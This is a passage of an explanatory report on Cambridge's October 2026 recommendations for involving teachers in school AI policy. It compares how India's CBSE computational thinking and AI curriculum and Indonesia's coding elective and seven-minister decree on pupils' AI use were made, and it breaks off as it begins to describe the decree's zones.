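# The Cambridge report on teachers and school AI policy in India and Indonesia

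## What the Cambridge report recommends and what it rests on

On 1 October 2026 Cambridge University Press & Assessment published *Shaping AI Policy and Practice in English Language Teaching*, a report with eight principles for the use of artificial intelligence in schools. Its main recommendation is that officials who write AI policy for schools should involve teachers. It also recommends that governments should pay for teachers to learn to use AI well and to question it. Within ten days, news outlets in India and Indonesia had reported this as advice to their own governments.

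Cambridge University Press & Assessment, which published the *Annual Report 2025–26*, is the part of the University of Cambridge that publishes books and runs examinations. It publishes academic work, school textbooks, Bibles and a dictionary, and runs a British examination board, OCR. Its English division, Cambridge English, works in English language teaching (ELT), which means teaching English to people whose first language is not English.

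Generative AI (GenAI) produces text, images, speech or code on request, and most people know it as a chatbot. English teachers encountered it early and could hardly avoid it. A chatbot can converse with a learner at any hour, correct an essay or write a reading passage at a chosen level of difficulty. It can also do a pupil's homework, since many English exercises require a paragraph of correct English, which GenAI can write in seconds.

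The report's recommendation on funding concerns teacher professional learning, which means training, coaching and shared practice for teachers already in work. This is separate from initial teacher training at a college, which takes much longer to change.

### The evidence behind it

The fullest press account is *Cambridge rekomendasikan perkuat peran guru dalam kebijakan AI*, published on 6 October by Antara News, Indonesia's national news agency. According to the article, Cambridge drew on research, its own earlier studies of how teachers use AI, and the best practice of English teachers in various countries who had adopted GenAI before others. The aim was to bring some structure to a field in which schools have mostly worked independently.

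According to the Cambridge report, many teachers are trying AI, often with no clear guidance, and their chief worry is how to prepare pupils for AI, so that they check what a chatbot tells them and use it to learn rather than to avoid learning.

The report's recommendations are expert judgement that draws on cases and earlier studies. Antara News mentions no trial, comparison group or count of the teachers consulted. This is a normal way to write policy principles, but it limits the conclusions they can support. Dr Evelina Galaczi, Cambridge's director of research for English and its spokesperson on the report, said that teachers who had experimented successfully with AI put professional judgement, human-centred practice and critical AI literacy first. She may well be right, but she is describing only teachers who succeeded. To find out whether those habits produced the success, researchers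 would also have to study teachers who had the same habits and failed, and teachers who ignored all three and did well.

Early adopters are unusual in other ways too. A teacher who used GenAI before her colleagues probably had a working internet connection, some spare time and a head teacher who did not object, so what she learned may not apply to a colleague with fifty pupils and one phone.

### The eight principles

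Antara News describes each principle in a phrase. Readers can infer from the wording what each one means for a ministry or a school, though some of this is open to dispute.

1. Involve teachers and learners in decisions. A ministry would need working teachers on the committees that write guidance and choose tools, and would have to release them from lessons to attend. A school could make a start with a staff meeting and a few pupils.
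2. Keep teachers learning. The principle specifies continuing learning, so a single workshop would not meet it. Tools change within months. The ministry needs a budget that recurs every year, and somebody to cover the lessons.
3. Make critical AI literacy part of the curriculum. Someone has to decide which subject takes it on and what gives way to make room.
4. Reform the frameworks for curriculum and assessment. This is probably the most expensive of the eight. If marks depend on a polished essay written at home, pupils have every reason to let a chatbot write it. A ministry could shift marks towards speaking, supervised writing or successive drafts, but then examiners must write new papers and teachers must prepare classes for them.
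5. Put human-centred outcomes first. As a phrase this is vague. In an English class it could mean judging a tool by whether pupils can talk to another person afterwards, and ignoring how many exercises they clicked through.
6. Build trust through ethical use and strong safeguards. Contracts would have to settle where a company keeps recordings of children's voices, for how long, and who answers a parent's complaint.
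7. Protect teachers' autonomy and professional judgement. A teacher could overrule an automated mark, or leave a tool unused.
8. Ensure fair access to high-quality tools. That means devices, connections and paid licences for the schools that cannot afford them.

Some of these recommendations conflict. If a teacher uses her autonomy to keep the chatbot switched off, her whole class goes without it, which is awkward for a ministry that has promised equal access. Committee seats and continuing training both take up teachers' time. A ministry with a fixed budget would want to know which of the eight to fund first, but the list as Antara News gives it includes no costs or ranking.

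### Critical AI literacy

The report's term "critical AI literacy" refers to the ability to use AI tools and to question their output, along with its sources, biases and effects. Republika's *Cambridge Dorong Pelibatan Guru dalam Penyusunan Kebijakan AI di Sekolah* (2026), a story in an Indonesian daily, comes closest to explaining what Cambridge wants from pupils. They should question whether AI output is accurate, recognise bias, and treat the technology as an aid to learning, never as a shortcut through an assignment.

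There are two parts to learn, skill in using chatbots and doubt about their answers, and a pupil can easily have one without the other. Teenagers who write fluent prompts may still believe every answer they get. A pupil who distrusts chatbots altogether has learned something, but not how to make use of one.

Pavilion ELT's *Unlocking AI’s potential in teaching and learning*, an article in a magazine for English teachers, warns of a bias that matters particularly in language classes, "linguistic homogenisation", in which standard norms push other varieties of English aside. For example, a pupil in Delhi might write in a letter that the school has "preponed" the exam, meaning moved it earlier. Readers around her would understand the word because it is ordinary Indian English, but a chatbot may well mark it as a mistake. With some critical AI literacy, she would consider whose English the chatbot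 is applying and who will read the letter, and then decide for herself instead of just deleting the word. The article says that AI outputs are not neutral and that teachers should discuss this with their classes. It also raises factual errors, the energy and water that AI systems consume, and the gap between well-resourced communities and the rest.

Several public bodies have written longer definitions. UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, published two competency frameworks in 2024. The one for students has twelve competencies under four headings: a human-centred mindset, the ethics of AI, AI techniques and applications, and the design of AI systems. Pupils move through three levels: understanding, applying and creating. The framework for teachers has fifteen competencies, under headings that include teaching methods and teachers' professional learning. In May 2025 the European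 Commission and the OECD, the group of mostly rich countries that runs the PISA school tests, issued a joint draft framework for primary and secondary schools. It groups 22 competences under engaging with AI, creating with it, managing it and designing it.

Cambridge's version, as reported in the press, is narrower than these. UNESCO and the OECD both expect pupils to learn something about how AI systems work and how people build them, while Cambridge's version covers checking, spotting bias and sensible use. That is a reasonable scope for an English lesson, since English teachers already teach pupils to ask who wrote a text and why. A ministry that wanted the whole UNESCO framework would also need computing teachers.

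### Four stages, with a chatbot as the example

The report's most concrete proposal is that teachers and learners contribute to the design, procurement, implementation and evaluation of GenAI tools. Procurement is how a school or government chooses and buys a tool. Khanna (2026) writes in *Cambridge Report Urges Teacher Involvement In Shaping India's AI Education Policy* that Cambridge recommends this "so that policy is grounded in classroom realities".

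Suppose that a ministry wants a chatbot with which twelve-year-olds can practise spoken English.

At the design stage, teachers know things that a software firm has to guess. They can provide the year's vocabulary list so that the chatbot doesn't use words pupils haven't been taught. They can also debate how often it should correct mistakes. A shy child who is interrupted at every missing "the" will soon give one-word answers, but errors that are never corrected become habits. Pupils can say what they would want to talk about. If the ministry is buying a finished product, most design decisions have already been made without it, and it can change only the settings and whatever else the seller agrees to change.

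Once the bids arrive, officials can compare prices and read the clauses on data, while teachers try each product in a classroom for a week. The teachers can find problems that the brochures don't mention, such as speech recognition that mishears the local accent, an app that needs a connection the school loses every afternoon, or a product that pupils can get to do their grammar homework. Unless the ministry gives these findings weight in the scoring, the cheapest bid wins and the teachers' week of testing is wasted.

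Teachers end up doing the work of implementation whether or not anyone has invited them to take part. They have to decide which lessons should use the chatbot, how forty pupils will share twelve tablets, and what to do when the chatbot gives a wrong but confident-sounding explanation of a grammar rule. The first schools to use it can pass their lesson plans and warnings on to the next.

For evaluation, the seller will supply figures for log-ins and minutes of use. Teachers can press for a more demanding measure, such as whether pupils can now hold a conversation with a person without using a chatbot. Teachers who helped choose the product have a reason to think well of it, so they should not be the only judges, and someone from outside should score recordings of the conversations. For the evaluation to matter, the ministry also has to be willing to cancel the contract.

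How much power this gives teachers depends on how their role is interpreted. Khanna wrote that teachers and learners should "contribute", while Antara News refers to their direct involvement. Either wording could mean consultation, in which officials ask teachers for their views but keep the decision, or co-design, in which teachers work with developers or officials to reach one. A ministry that sent teachers a questionnaire and one that gave them a vote on the contract could both say they had followed Cambridge's advice.

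### General advice with a local address

Cambridge English's announcement, *Policymakers must give teachers a stronger voice on AI policy in schools*, names no country in its headline, but the press stories do. Khanna, writing for the news site Rediff on the day of publication, opened with what policymakers in India should do. Five days later, Antara News opened with Cambridge's recommendations to policymakers in Indonesia.

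The stories look like versions of one text. Both list the four stages in the same order, and both quote Galaczi, starting with her remark that policy struggles to keep up with technology. In the Indonesian version, she adds that teachers "in Indonesia and various other countries" have ended up responsible for working out what good use of AI looks like. The Jakarta Post's *Indonesian teachers need a say in school AI policies, Cambridge says* (2026) has nearly the same wording, with teachers "in Indonesia and worldwide" quietly taking on the job. Only the country's name would need to change to suit another market, so Cambridge's press office most likely sent out a release for each one.

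The findings in these stories are about teachers in many countries. Antara News cites no Indonesian survey or school. The report may include an Indian or Indonesian case, but the advice reported in the press does not depend on one, and it does not assess the rules that either government had already made. An official in Delhi or Jakarta would do best to treat it as general advice presented to a local audience.

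Editors emphasized different parts of that common text. The Indian story emphasizes collaboration. Khanna speaks of policymakers working closely with teachers and of the need to "build on initial efforts" on investment in training. She thereby credits someone, presumably the Indian authorities, with having started. Her summary also covers the curriculum, safeguards and fair access to tools.

The Indonesian stories put more emphasis on the gap between teachers' use of AI and policy. Republika reported that teachers in various countries have started using AI without clear policy direction, and that education policy has not kept pace. The Jakarta Post focused on the burden on teachers and their claim to a say. *Hadapi Tantangan AI di Sektor Pendidikan, Pemerintah Didorong Berinvestasi Pada Profesionalitas Guru* (Pratiwi, 2026) takes a similar line but puts investment first. Its headline is about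 pressure on the government to invest in teachers' professionalism, and the involvement of teachers and pupils comes second.

The small difference in emphasis mostly reflects what an editor thought would interest readers, rather than a difference between the two school systems.

### Cambridge's earlier papers

Very little in the October report is new for Cambridge. Its position goes back at least to *Generative AI and Language Education*, a paper in its series Cambridge Papers in English Language Education. That paper was meant to give a critical perspective on GenAI in second language teaching, as a foundation for decisions on policy and practice. Its intended readers included teachers, coursebook writers, test developers and policymakers. It consisted mostly of questions, with further papers planned on learning, teaching, assessment and ethics.

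*Exploring the Impact of Generative AI on Language Education*, one of the papers in the series, reported what English teachers thought. It also placed them between two opposite government policies, Sweden's move back to printed books and the Singapore education ministry's use of AI.

Galaczi signed a short general statement, Cambridge English's *Generative AI for English*, which is warmer in tone. In it she wrote that Cambridge is "excited by the possibilities" but that the risks call for robust principles to guide practice. The statement ties this to the communicative approach, the view that people learn a language by using it with one another. On that view, AI has to support the social and emotional side of learning as well as knowledge and skills. The October report's "human-centred outcomes" are recognisably the same idea.

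Cambridge English's *Cambridge sets six principles for ethical AI in language education* introduced the principles in 2025 for a different audience. The first, as listed by the trade site CFOtech UK, is that AI systems must match the standards of human examiners. That applies to firms that build and sell automated tests, including Cambridge. The accompanying statement spoke of keeping a human in the loop, meaning that a person can check and overrule the machine, and warned that AI without an ethical framework could lose people's trust. By October 2026, trust and safeguards remained as one of eight principles, and most of the other seven were tasks for ministries and schools.

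In an earlier report on nurturing "uniquely human strengths" in education, Cambridge University Press & Assessment asked readers who needed to be more involved in policy in their own system, and what engaging them properly would look like. It also asked what is lost when classrooms lack enough well-trained teachers. The October report says teachers and learners need to be more involved, and treats the answer to the last question as settled.

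The last step before the report was a meeting in Kuala Lumpur on 23 and 24 April 2026. Cambridge English (2026) says it brought together more than 200 senior people from education ministries, schools and its partner organisations across Asia Pacific. Speakers from Indonesia, Malaysia, Thailand and Vietnam described what their countries were doing. Cambridge launched a white paper there on AI in language education, which Galaczi said would give education systems practical direction. It also launched the Cambridge Teacher's Hub, a platform for teachers' continuing professional development.

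### What Cambridge sells

Cambridge advises governments to spend on teachers' learning, which is one of the things it sells. Its pairing of a white paper with a platform in Kuala Lumpur illustrates this difficulty. Cambridge English offers courses, examinations such as IELTS and Linguaskill, teaching qualifications and consultancy. Its best-known teaching qualifications are CELTA and DELTA, for people who teach English to adults and others, and the Teaching Knowledge Test. In January 2026 the company publicised a study which found that employers in English language teaching ask for CELTA more than any other qualification.

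Cambridge also has products for the AI market. Cambridge International's *Cambridge Outlook magazine issue 47* introduces teachers who have joined a new professional development course on AI in the classroom. *Ethical AI Use in English Language Education*, from The International Research Foundation for English Language Education (TIRF), mentions that Cambridge offers schools a support service called AI Readiness for Schools. At the April summit, Min Qu, the regional commercial director, said that demand was growing across Asia Pacific "for solutions that apply AI in practical ways". The press release that carries this sales message also quotes Galaczi on research.

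This interest can shape which questions get asked, even if everyone acted in good faith. An organisation that trains teachers will tend to see a lack of training as the problem. It has good access to the schools where training went well, because those are its customers. It has less reason to ask whether a ministry would help pupils more by spending the same money on smaller classes or more books, or whether a school might sensibly leave GenAI alone for a year or two. The evidence for the principles comes from early adopters and best practice, which leaves room for this kind of choice about what to ask.

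If this report sets standards for a market Cambridge works in, it is not the only one to do so. Cambridge sells English tests, and in May 2026 Cambridge English published a report on English tests that people take at home. It gave six principles for making them secure and warned that convenience must not weaken security. The warning may be sound, and it may also be harder for a cheaper rival to follow.

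However, Cambridge is part of a university and has no shareholders, though it still has to sell things to cover its costs. Its researchers know English teaching well, and most organisations with that knowledge also have a stake in the subject. Some of the eight principles are also inconvenient for a seller. If teachers test products before a ministry buys them, they will test Cambridge's too, and may prefer another. Teachers with real autonomy can choose not to use a licensed tool. Exam reform could disrupt Cambridge's business, which depends on exams, although it could also bring in orders for new ones.

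The strongest reply is that the recommendation does not commit anyone to a supplier. A ministry can accept that teachers need training in AI and provide it through its own colleges, or put the contract out to tender and have Cambridge compete for it. Studies can show whether the training helps pupils, whoever recommended it. But until a government has looked at such studies, it has good reason to keep those who advise it to buy training separate from those who sell it.

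## How India has made its school AI policy

India launched an AI curriculum for Classes 3 to 8 (pupils aged roughly eight to fourteen) on 1 April 2026, six months before Cambridge published its advice. Officials produced a fair number of documents, including a curriculum with its authors' names, circulars to principals and notices of training. These documents show what officials decided, whom they appointed and what they promised, but they are weak evidence of what happens in classrooms. For example, a circular to principals about encouraging teachers to watch a webinar doesn't show how many watched.

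### Who decides

The Ministry of Education sets national policy. The main policy document is the National Education Policy of 2020, under which pupils should learn AI, coding and data science as well as mathematics. NCERT, the National Council of Educational Research and Training, turns policy into a curriculum framework and writes textbooks. CBSE, the Central Board of Secondary Education, is an autonomous body under the ministry that sets syllabuses and examinations for its affiliated schools. The states run most government schools and have their own boards, so a CBSE syllabus does not automatically apply in state-board schools.

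The AI plan made these divisions less clear. When the ministry announced it in October 2025, NDTV reported that all schools would teach AI from the 2026–27 session. But CBSE wrote the curriculum and addressed the launch circular to the heads of its own affiliated schools (CBSE, 2026). It sent copies to the bodies that run central government, military and tribal residential schools, and to the education departments of some states and territories, including Delhi, Sikkim, Andhra Pradesh and Jharkhand. Uttar Pradesh, Maharashtra and Bihar, which have very large boards of their own, are not on the list of recipients.

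CBSE was also inconsistent about how binding the curriculum was. The launch circular "advised" schools to take the necessary steps. Eight days later, in CBSE's *Students’ and Teachers’ Resource books for course on Computational Thinking* (2026), the same director wrote of a mandate and a "unified national curriculum". State-board schools, such as those in Pune, received neither letter from CBSE.

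### What pupils are supposed to learn

The subject's full name is Computational Thinking and Artificial Intelligence. Computational thinking, which takes up most of the subject's timetable, means breaking a problem into parts, spotting patterns and writing out the steps of a solution, with or without a computer.

CBSE's curriculum, *Computational Thinking and Artificial Intelligence*, suggests 50 hours a year in Classes 3 to 5. Teachers fit these hours into mathematics and The World Around Us, a subject that combines science and social studies. Children work on number sequences, mirror images, routes across a grid and puzzles with several clues. They also learn the parts of a computer, some internet safety and simple coding with blocks. AI comes later because the curriculum treats computational thinking as the foundation for it. Class 3 children mostly do logic puzzles under this syllabus,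 although Governance Now's headline, *Class 3 kids will learn AI soon*, matched the ministry's announcement.

In Classes 6 to 8 the allowance rises to 100 hours a year. CBSE gives 40 hours to harder computational thinking, 20 to basic concepts of AI and 40 to projects that combine subjects. Over the six years, AI concepts get 60 of the 450 hours, or about 13 per cent, and some projects will add to the time spent on AI.

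The syllabus for those 60 hours is ambitious. Class 6 pupils learn the difference between automation and AI, three ways machines learn, and how to protect their privacy and passwords. In Class 7 they learn about regression, which predicts a number from past data, and classification and clustering, two ways of sorting things into groups. They also learn what bias in AI means and look for situations where a system gives unfair results. In its general argument, the curriculum goes further and calls for regular teaching on how to verify information and notice when one relies on AI too much.

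CBSE's case for starting with puzzles depends on the claim that practising decomposition and pattern-finding helps children develop the thinking skills to understand AI. It cites an article on science and engineering teaching in support. The claim is plausible for pupils who will one day program. It is harder to see how mirror-image puzzles help a pupil notice that a chatbot has invented a quotation, which is closer to what Cambridge means by critical AI literacy. The Class 6 to 8 lessons on bias and verification have to teach that skill. Computer teachers are to give the AI lessons, and English is included mainly as one of the subjects that projects can draw on.

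### How far it had got by late 2026

In a news agency report from 10 October 2025, carried by The Week as *Centre to introduce AI in school curriculum from Class 3 onwards* (2025), the school education secretary said the country needed to move quickly so that pupils and teachers would be ready within two to three years. The school year in which AI was due to be introduced was less than six months away.

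Later that month, Pandit (2025) reported that training, curriculum materials and digital content would be ready by December. The ministry launched the curriculum on 1 April, as the new school year began. According to the Ministry of Education's *Union Education Minister launches CBSE’s new curriculum on Computational Thinking* (2026), the minister, Dharmendra Pradhan, said that "comprehensive teacher handbooks" supported it. CBSE told principals on 9 April that the handbooks were now on its website, more than three months after the promised date.

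The handbooks follow the chapters of the mathematics textbooks, so that a teacher can take a few extra questions as she reaches each topic. CBSE asked teachers to let children think before helping them, and to care more about reasoning than the right answer. This is good advice, but a teacher with a large class and a syllabus to finish may not have enough time to follow it.

In May the secretary, Sanjay Kumar, described a later start, with teachers training during the summer break and beginning to teach the subject when schools reopened (News On AIR, *NCERT & CBSE jointly introduced computational thinking and AI curriculum*, 2026). By early December CBSE had issued 86 circulars for the year, and none of their titles mentions a count of schools teaching the subject or an evaluation of it. The teaching may be going well in thousands of classrooms, but the official record doesn't show whether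 it is.

Much more is known about Class 9, because the plan for it failed publicly. In April CBSE stopped its existing AI courses for Class 9 and promised that NCERT would supply modules for Classes 9 to 12, which schools would assess internally. NCERT released an introductory module on 23 October, more than halfway through the school year. It lasts 20 hours and, according to Hindustan Times' *Hands-On Learning* (2026), NCERT developed it with faculty from two of the Indian Institutes of Technology (IITs), the country's leading engineering colleges. Six days after the release, CBSE dropped the modules for the pupils then in Class 9.

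*सिलेबस में फिर बदलाव* (2026), a story in the Hindi daily Patrika, reports the board's explanation that the change applies only to this year's batch and is meant to fit the new subjects to an implementation schedule. The board gave no further reason. Two other planned subjects, whose textbooks had not yet appeared, were dropped at the same time. Unfinished preparation is therefore a reasonable guess, although the NCERT module was finished.

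Hindustan Times' *CBSE revises Class 9 scheme 6th time in 7 months* (2026) places the decision in a longer series of changes, several of which concerned the rules on studying three languages, not AI. The October decision is also compatible with an older timetable, reported in Free Press Journal's *CBSE Unveils New Curriculum For Classes 9–10 From 2026–27*, under which the subject becomes compulsory in Class 9 in 2027, with the first board examination expected in 2029. The decision disadvantages one year group, who lost the old AI courses in April and the new modules in October. Unless one of the optional skill subjects covers AI, they may spend Class 9 without any formal teaching about it.

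### Rules for using AI tools

Everything described so far concerns teaching pupils about AI. India's national bodies have written much less about whether pupils may use chatbots for homework or teachers may use them to mark it.

CBSE's *Circulars* (2026) lists the board's circulars and notifications for the year. The titles that mention AI are about the new curriculum, teacher training and a national AI literacy campaign. None mentions rules on AI in homework, marking or lesson planning, or on which AI products a school may give to children, so a teacher who suspects that students used AI to write their essays would struggle to find the board's policy. A document could still contain such rules without mentioning them in its title, and states or individual schools may have their own.

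The curriculum lets schools choose their own platform for projects, and CBSE recommends free and open-source software so that every school can take part. This keeps schools from being tied to one supplier, but the curriculum does not specify who checks how a product handles children's data before a class uses it.

NCERT's module, which is for pupils, comes closer to addressing the homework problem. Hindustan Times' *NCERT releases AI module for Classes 9 to 12* (2026) describes five units, including one on why AI gets things wrong and another on data privacy and responsible use. The New Indian Express' *NCERT introduces module on Computational Thinking and Artificial Intelligence for grades 9-12* (2026) reports that NCERT stresses misinformation and "critical verification" of what AI produces. A pupil who took this course would know why copying a chatbot's essay is a bad idea, but not what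 would happen if she did it.

### Who wrote the curriculum

CBSE names ten people on the expert committee for Classes 3 to 8. The chair, Karthik Raman, is a professor of data science and AI at IIT Madras.

| Members | Number | Background |
|---|---|---|
| Academics in engineering, data science or technology | 5 | IIT Madras (two), a technology institute in Jaipur, a technical teacher training institute in Bhopal, Dhirubhai Ambani University |
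| Academics in education | 2 | Azim Premji University |
| Board official | 1 | CBSE |
| "Field experts" | 2 | One with engineering and management degrees, one trained in business, computer science and animation |
| Serving schoolteachers | 0 | None listed as such |

The education academics matter because one works on mathematics teaching, and most of the syllabus for younger children is mathematics. But the committee was designing lessons for eight-year-olds, and no member is listed as currently teaching children that age or as having a background in language teaching.

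Some teachers probably took part. Shukla (2026), in *CBSE launches computational thinking, AI curriculum for Classes 3 to 8*, mentions several mathematics and computer science teachers and principals in connection with the syllabi, along with a creative learning centre at IIT Gandhinagar. In its acknowledgements, CBSE thanks NCERT for its input but doesn't name these teachers, so their number and influence remain unknown.

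The ministry called its method a "consultative process". It held a stakeholder consultation on 29 October 2025. According to Governance Now, those present were CBSE, NCERT, the two organisations that run the central government's own schools, and external experts. Apart from the experts, all were central government bodies. NDTV reported that the ministry was also working with state education departments on the design.

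The timing suggests that the meeting discussed a plan, not a finished draft. CBSE had already appointed the committee, and a footnote in the curriculum shows that its writers looked up an article on 26 November, four weeks after the meeting. Neither the curriculum nor the ministry's launch release mentions a draft that teachers could comment on, a summary of comments or any changes made in response. There may have been an unpublished round of consultation, but teachers outside it would have had no way to see what their colleagues had asked for or whether the committee had listened.

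CBSE has held such meetings on skill education, the vocational part of the timetable. It ran consultative workshops on the subject at its headquarters in May and August 2026.

### Training for teachers

In October 2025 the secretary said the main difficulty was reaching more than one crore (ten million) teachers. The ministry promised to do this through NISHTHA, its national training programme for working teachers, according to Outlook India's *MoE Announces AI Curriculum from Class 3 Onwards*.

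To train ten million teachers within three years, officials would have to train over 9,000 a day, including weekends. Giving each teacher one day of face-to-face training, in groups of fifty, would take 200,000 workshops. The ministry's launch release and CBSE's circulars on the curriculum don't include a budget, the hours of training per teacher or the number of teachers trained, so the provision per teacher can't be calculated. Each ₹100 crore (one billion rupees) that a government put into such a programme would come to only ₹100 per teacher. The first stage is more manageable, because CBSE's own schools need far fewer teachers for Classes 3 to 8 than the secretary's figure of ten million.

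CBSE itself offered those teachers little preparation. On 27 April it sent principals *Webinar regarding Computational Thinking and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an invitation to a YouTube session at 4 p.m. the next day on the curriculum, teaching approaches and practical strategies. Even if the session ran for two hours and every teacher watched all of it, they would have had two hours of preparation for a subject that takes up 50 or 100 hours a year.

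The board also made computational thinking and AI its training theme for the year. Free Press Journal's *CBSE To Implement ‘Computational Thinking &amp; AI’ Curriculum For Classes 3–8* (2026) reports that schools would run the workshops and expert sessions themselves. This probably works in a well-funded private school in Bengaluru that can invite a speaker, but a small school with one computer teacher has to find the expertise that the training was meant to provide. India Education Diary's *CBSE and IIT Gandhinagar Launch New Season of 3030 Eklavya* (2026) describes an eight-part online series, added in August, that explains AI with matchboxes and other everyday objects. The series should suit schools without many devices, though it can't give teachers feedback on their own lessons.

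During 2026 CBSE issued three notices of training for teachers of AI, one for Classes 11 and 12 and the others for sessions in Jaipur and Kochi. It issued nineteen for face-to-face programmes on skill education in Classes 6 to 8, many of them covering several cities, so it can evidently organise training across the country for a new compulsory subject. For the AI curriculum in the same classes, its list of notifications shows only the one webinar. The list may not include NISHTHA courses or the summer sessions that Kumar promised, so teachers may have received more training than it shows.

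### Objections and official replies

No teachers' union or association appears in the curriculum's acknowledgements, in the ministry's account of the launch or among the bodies named as attending the October consultation. Patrika reports questions about the repeated changes to Class 9 but does not say that any teachers' body or researcher raised them. The only education researchers whose views appear in these sources are the two from Azim Premji University, who sat on the committee. The sources contain no published exchange in which teachers object and the ministry answers them.

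Officials have responded to some objections, including that Indian schools differ enormously in equipment and staff training. A board official told Free Press Journal that the scheme had to be "uniform and consistent across all jurisdictions", but added that CBSE was mindful of conditions on the ground. More practically, CBSE calls for "unplugged" learning, meaning activities that need no computer, and NCERT says teachers can run its module with or without devices.

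Unplugged worksheets answer the objection about equipment fairly well for logic puzzles and discussions of privacy, but less convincingly for GenAI. Pupils can learn on paper that chatbots make mistakes, but they need access to a chatbot to practise checking a real answer to their own question, and only some schools will be able to offer that. The worksheets also don't address differences in teacher training. If anything, they require more of the teacher, who has to lead the discussion without a program to guide the lesson.

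The only official reply on the pace of change came from CBSE in October, about its implementation schedule, and it will not have reassured schools that had planned for the modules.

### India and the Cambridge recommendations

India comes closest to Cambridge's advice on critical AI literacy. The curriculum for Classes 6 to 8 covers bias, privacy and over-reliance, and goes beyond the Cambridge version by teaching how machines learn. However, pupils learn this mainly in computing lessons, while Cambridge's advice was about English. Similarly, CBSE wants projects, reflective journals and debates used for assessment in the new subject, but its curriculum does not change how English is assessed.

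India has made it possible to teach lessons without tools, which is sensible and cheap, whereas the Cambridge report recommends good tools for every school. Teachers keep a good deal of autonomy over chatbots because CBSE has announced no rules on them. Without such rules, India does not yet meet the report's recommendation on safeguards, at least at the level of the national board.

India has made the initial efforts at professional learning that Khanna mentioned, with a training theme, handbooks, a webinar and a promise of NISHTHA courses. Sustained investment in Cambridge's sense would need a published budget and a count of the teachers reached, but the official documents on the curriculum include neither.

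The widest gap is in teacher involvement. India's record shows that experts drafted the policy and government bodies consulted one another, with a few unnamed teachers involved at some stage. It shows no role for teachers in choosing tools or judging whether the curriculum works. NCERT's module is written, but because of the delay in Class 9, CBSE's schools may not need it for that class until 2027. Officials could use the time before then to try the module with serving teachers and publish what they change.

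## How Indonesia has made its school AI policy

Indonesia's coding and AI subject began in July 2025, nine months before India launched its own. It is optional for both schools and pupils. In March 2026 seven ministers signed a decree limiting pupils' use of AI tools. India's national board has announced no rules on such use. Indonesia's AI subject and its decree are compatible in principle, since a child can learn how a chatbot works without using one for homework. Following both is harder in an English lesson, where a chatbot is the most obvious thing to practise on.

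### Who decides

The Ministry of Primary and Secondary Education (Kemendikdasmen), led by Abdul Mu'ti, sets the national curriculum. The Ministry of Religious Affairs supervises madrasahs, Islamic schools that teach both general and religious subjects. The coding and AI subject formally applies to both systems, because the national timetables list each type of madrasah beside the equivalent school. However, the Ministry of Religious Affairs issues its own rules on how madrasahs implement the curriculum.

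Regional governments, rather than the two ministries, run most state schools from day to day. Districts and cities are responsible for primary and junior secondary schools, and provinces for senior secondary ones. They employ teachers and pay for much of the equipment. The minister can add a subject to the timetable, but a district with a small budget may not have anyone to teach it.

### An elective with one condition

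Mu'ti signed the regulation on 11 July 2025, a few days before the new school year. Kemendikdasmen's *Peraturan Menteri Pendidikan Dasar dan Menengah Republik Indonesia Nomor 13 Tahun 2025* (2025) amended the existing curriculum regulation so that schools would introduce the elective in stages from 2025–26. A school may offer it "according to the resources it has", and pupils may choose it according to their interests. That wording sets no minimum number of computers or connection speed, so in practice each school judges whether it is ready.

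The subject starts in class 5, when pupils are about eleven. Primary pupils get two lessons a week. The hours for secondary pupils come from the regulation's timetables, and the hours for classes 11 and 12 apply to general schools, not vocational ones.

| Class | Lessons a week | Minutes per lesson | Clock hours a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 and 8 | 2 | 40 | 48 |
| 9 | 2 | 40 | 43 |
| 10 | 2 | 45 | 54 |
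| 11 | 5 | 45 | 135 |
| 12 | 5 | 45 | 120 |

A pupil who took AI every year from Class 7 would have about 450 hours of lessons, the same total India plans for Classes 3 to 8. More than half of those hours would come in the last two years, when pupils choose four or five electives and AI is an option alongside physics, economics and advanced English.

The ministry's background paper had first proposed four lessons a week for classes 11 and 12. Antara's *Mendikdasmen membenarkan naskah akademik coding AI sudah beredar* summarises the paper, which Mu'ti confirmed as official in March 2025. Nearly every other elective in those years has five lessons, so the fifth lesson was probably added more to fit the timetable than because of AI.

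The primary syllabus in that paper is modest and mostly sensible. Children solve everyday problems in ordered steps, using building blocks or pieces of a picture, and follow conditional instructions by marching in formation or using a simple block-based program. In the AI part, they learn to tell AI from other technology, to see how an input becomes an output, and to use AI ethically. They also learn to understand technological dystopia, a topic that class 5 teachers might want guidance on teaching.

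### One school in four

On 2 October 2026, the day after Cambridge published its report, Mu'ti told a national education convention in Bali that only 25 per cent of schools were teaching coding and AI. The figure came from his ministry's data, according to Jawa Pos' *Kemendikdasmen Berharap Pembelajaran Coding dan AI Kian Masif* (2026).

The figure is a share of schools, and the share of pupils could be quite different. If the schools that offer the subject are mostly large city schools, more than a quarter of pupils could have the option of taking it, though some of them will have chosen something else. The ministry's data may also leave out madrasahs, because they come under another ministry.

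The figure doesn't show what share of eligible schools teach the subject, because the regulation doesn't define an eligible school. If only a quarter of schools have the teachers and equipment, the policy has already reached every school it was meant for, but if half have them, half of those schools have decided against teaching it. Mu'ti evidently considers the figure too low. Harian Jogja's *Mendikdasmen Ungkap Baru 25 Persen Sekolah Ajarkan Coding* (2026) reports that he wants the subject to spread and that teachers first need to be better prepared for it.

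### The decree on AI tools

The seven ministers signed their joint decree on 12 March 2026. Its full title, as given in VOI's *Government Issues SKB 7 Ministers to Manage the Use of AI*, refers to the use and learning of digital technology and AI in formal, non-formal and informal education. In Indonesian law, informal education includes what children learn at home, so on paper the guidelines also apply outside schools. Mu'ti was among the signatories, as were the religious affairs minister and the home affairs minister, whose ministry oversees the regional governments that run the schools.

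Antara's *Indonesia sets rules for AI digital tech use in education* gives the clearest account of the main restriction, which comes from Pratikno, the coordinating minister whose office put the policy together. Primary and secondary pupils may not use "instant" AI applications that directly answer users' questions. They may still use AI made specifically for education that supports structured learning. Pratikno gave the example of a robotics simulation in a primary school.

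Robotics is easy to classify, but a chatbot for practising spoken English is harder. It answers whatever pupils say to it, which sounds like instant AI, but a firm may have designed it for language lessons and limited it to class 7 vocabulary. A school would need to know who decides whether a product counts as educational, and Pratikno's description does not specify this.

The age limits are also unclear. Antara reports that the decree has guidelines on minimum ages, types of use and duration for each level of education, with tighter control for younger children, but Antara doesn't give the ages. A separate regulation from the communications ministry does set a specific age limit, banning social media for children under 16 in stages from 28 March 2026. *Indonesian schools ministry to regulate screen time for students* (Uli, 2026) reported that Mu'ti's ministry was preparing guidelines on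 school devices to support the regulation.

Much more detail on the decree comes from a small local news site in Karawang, West Java. Miroji (2026), in *Students Must Know! SKB 7 Ministers Set Red Zones for Using AI*, describes three zones:

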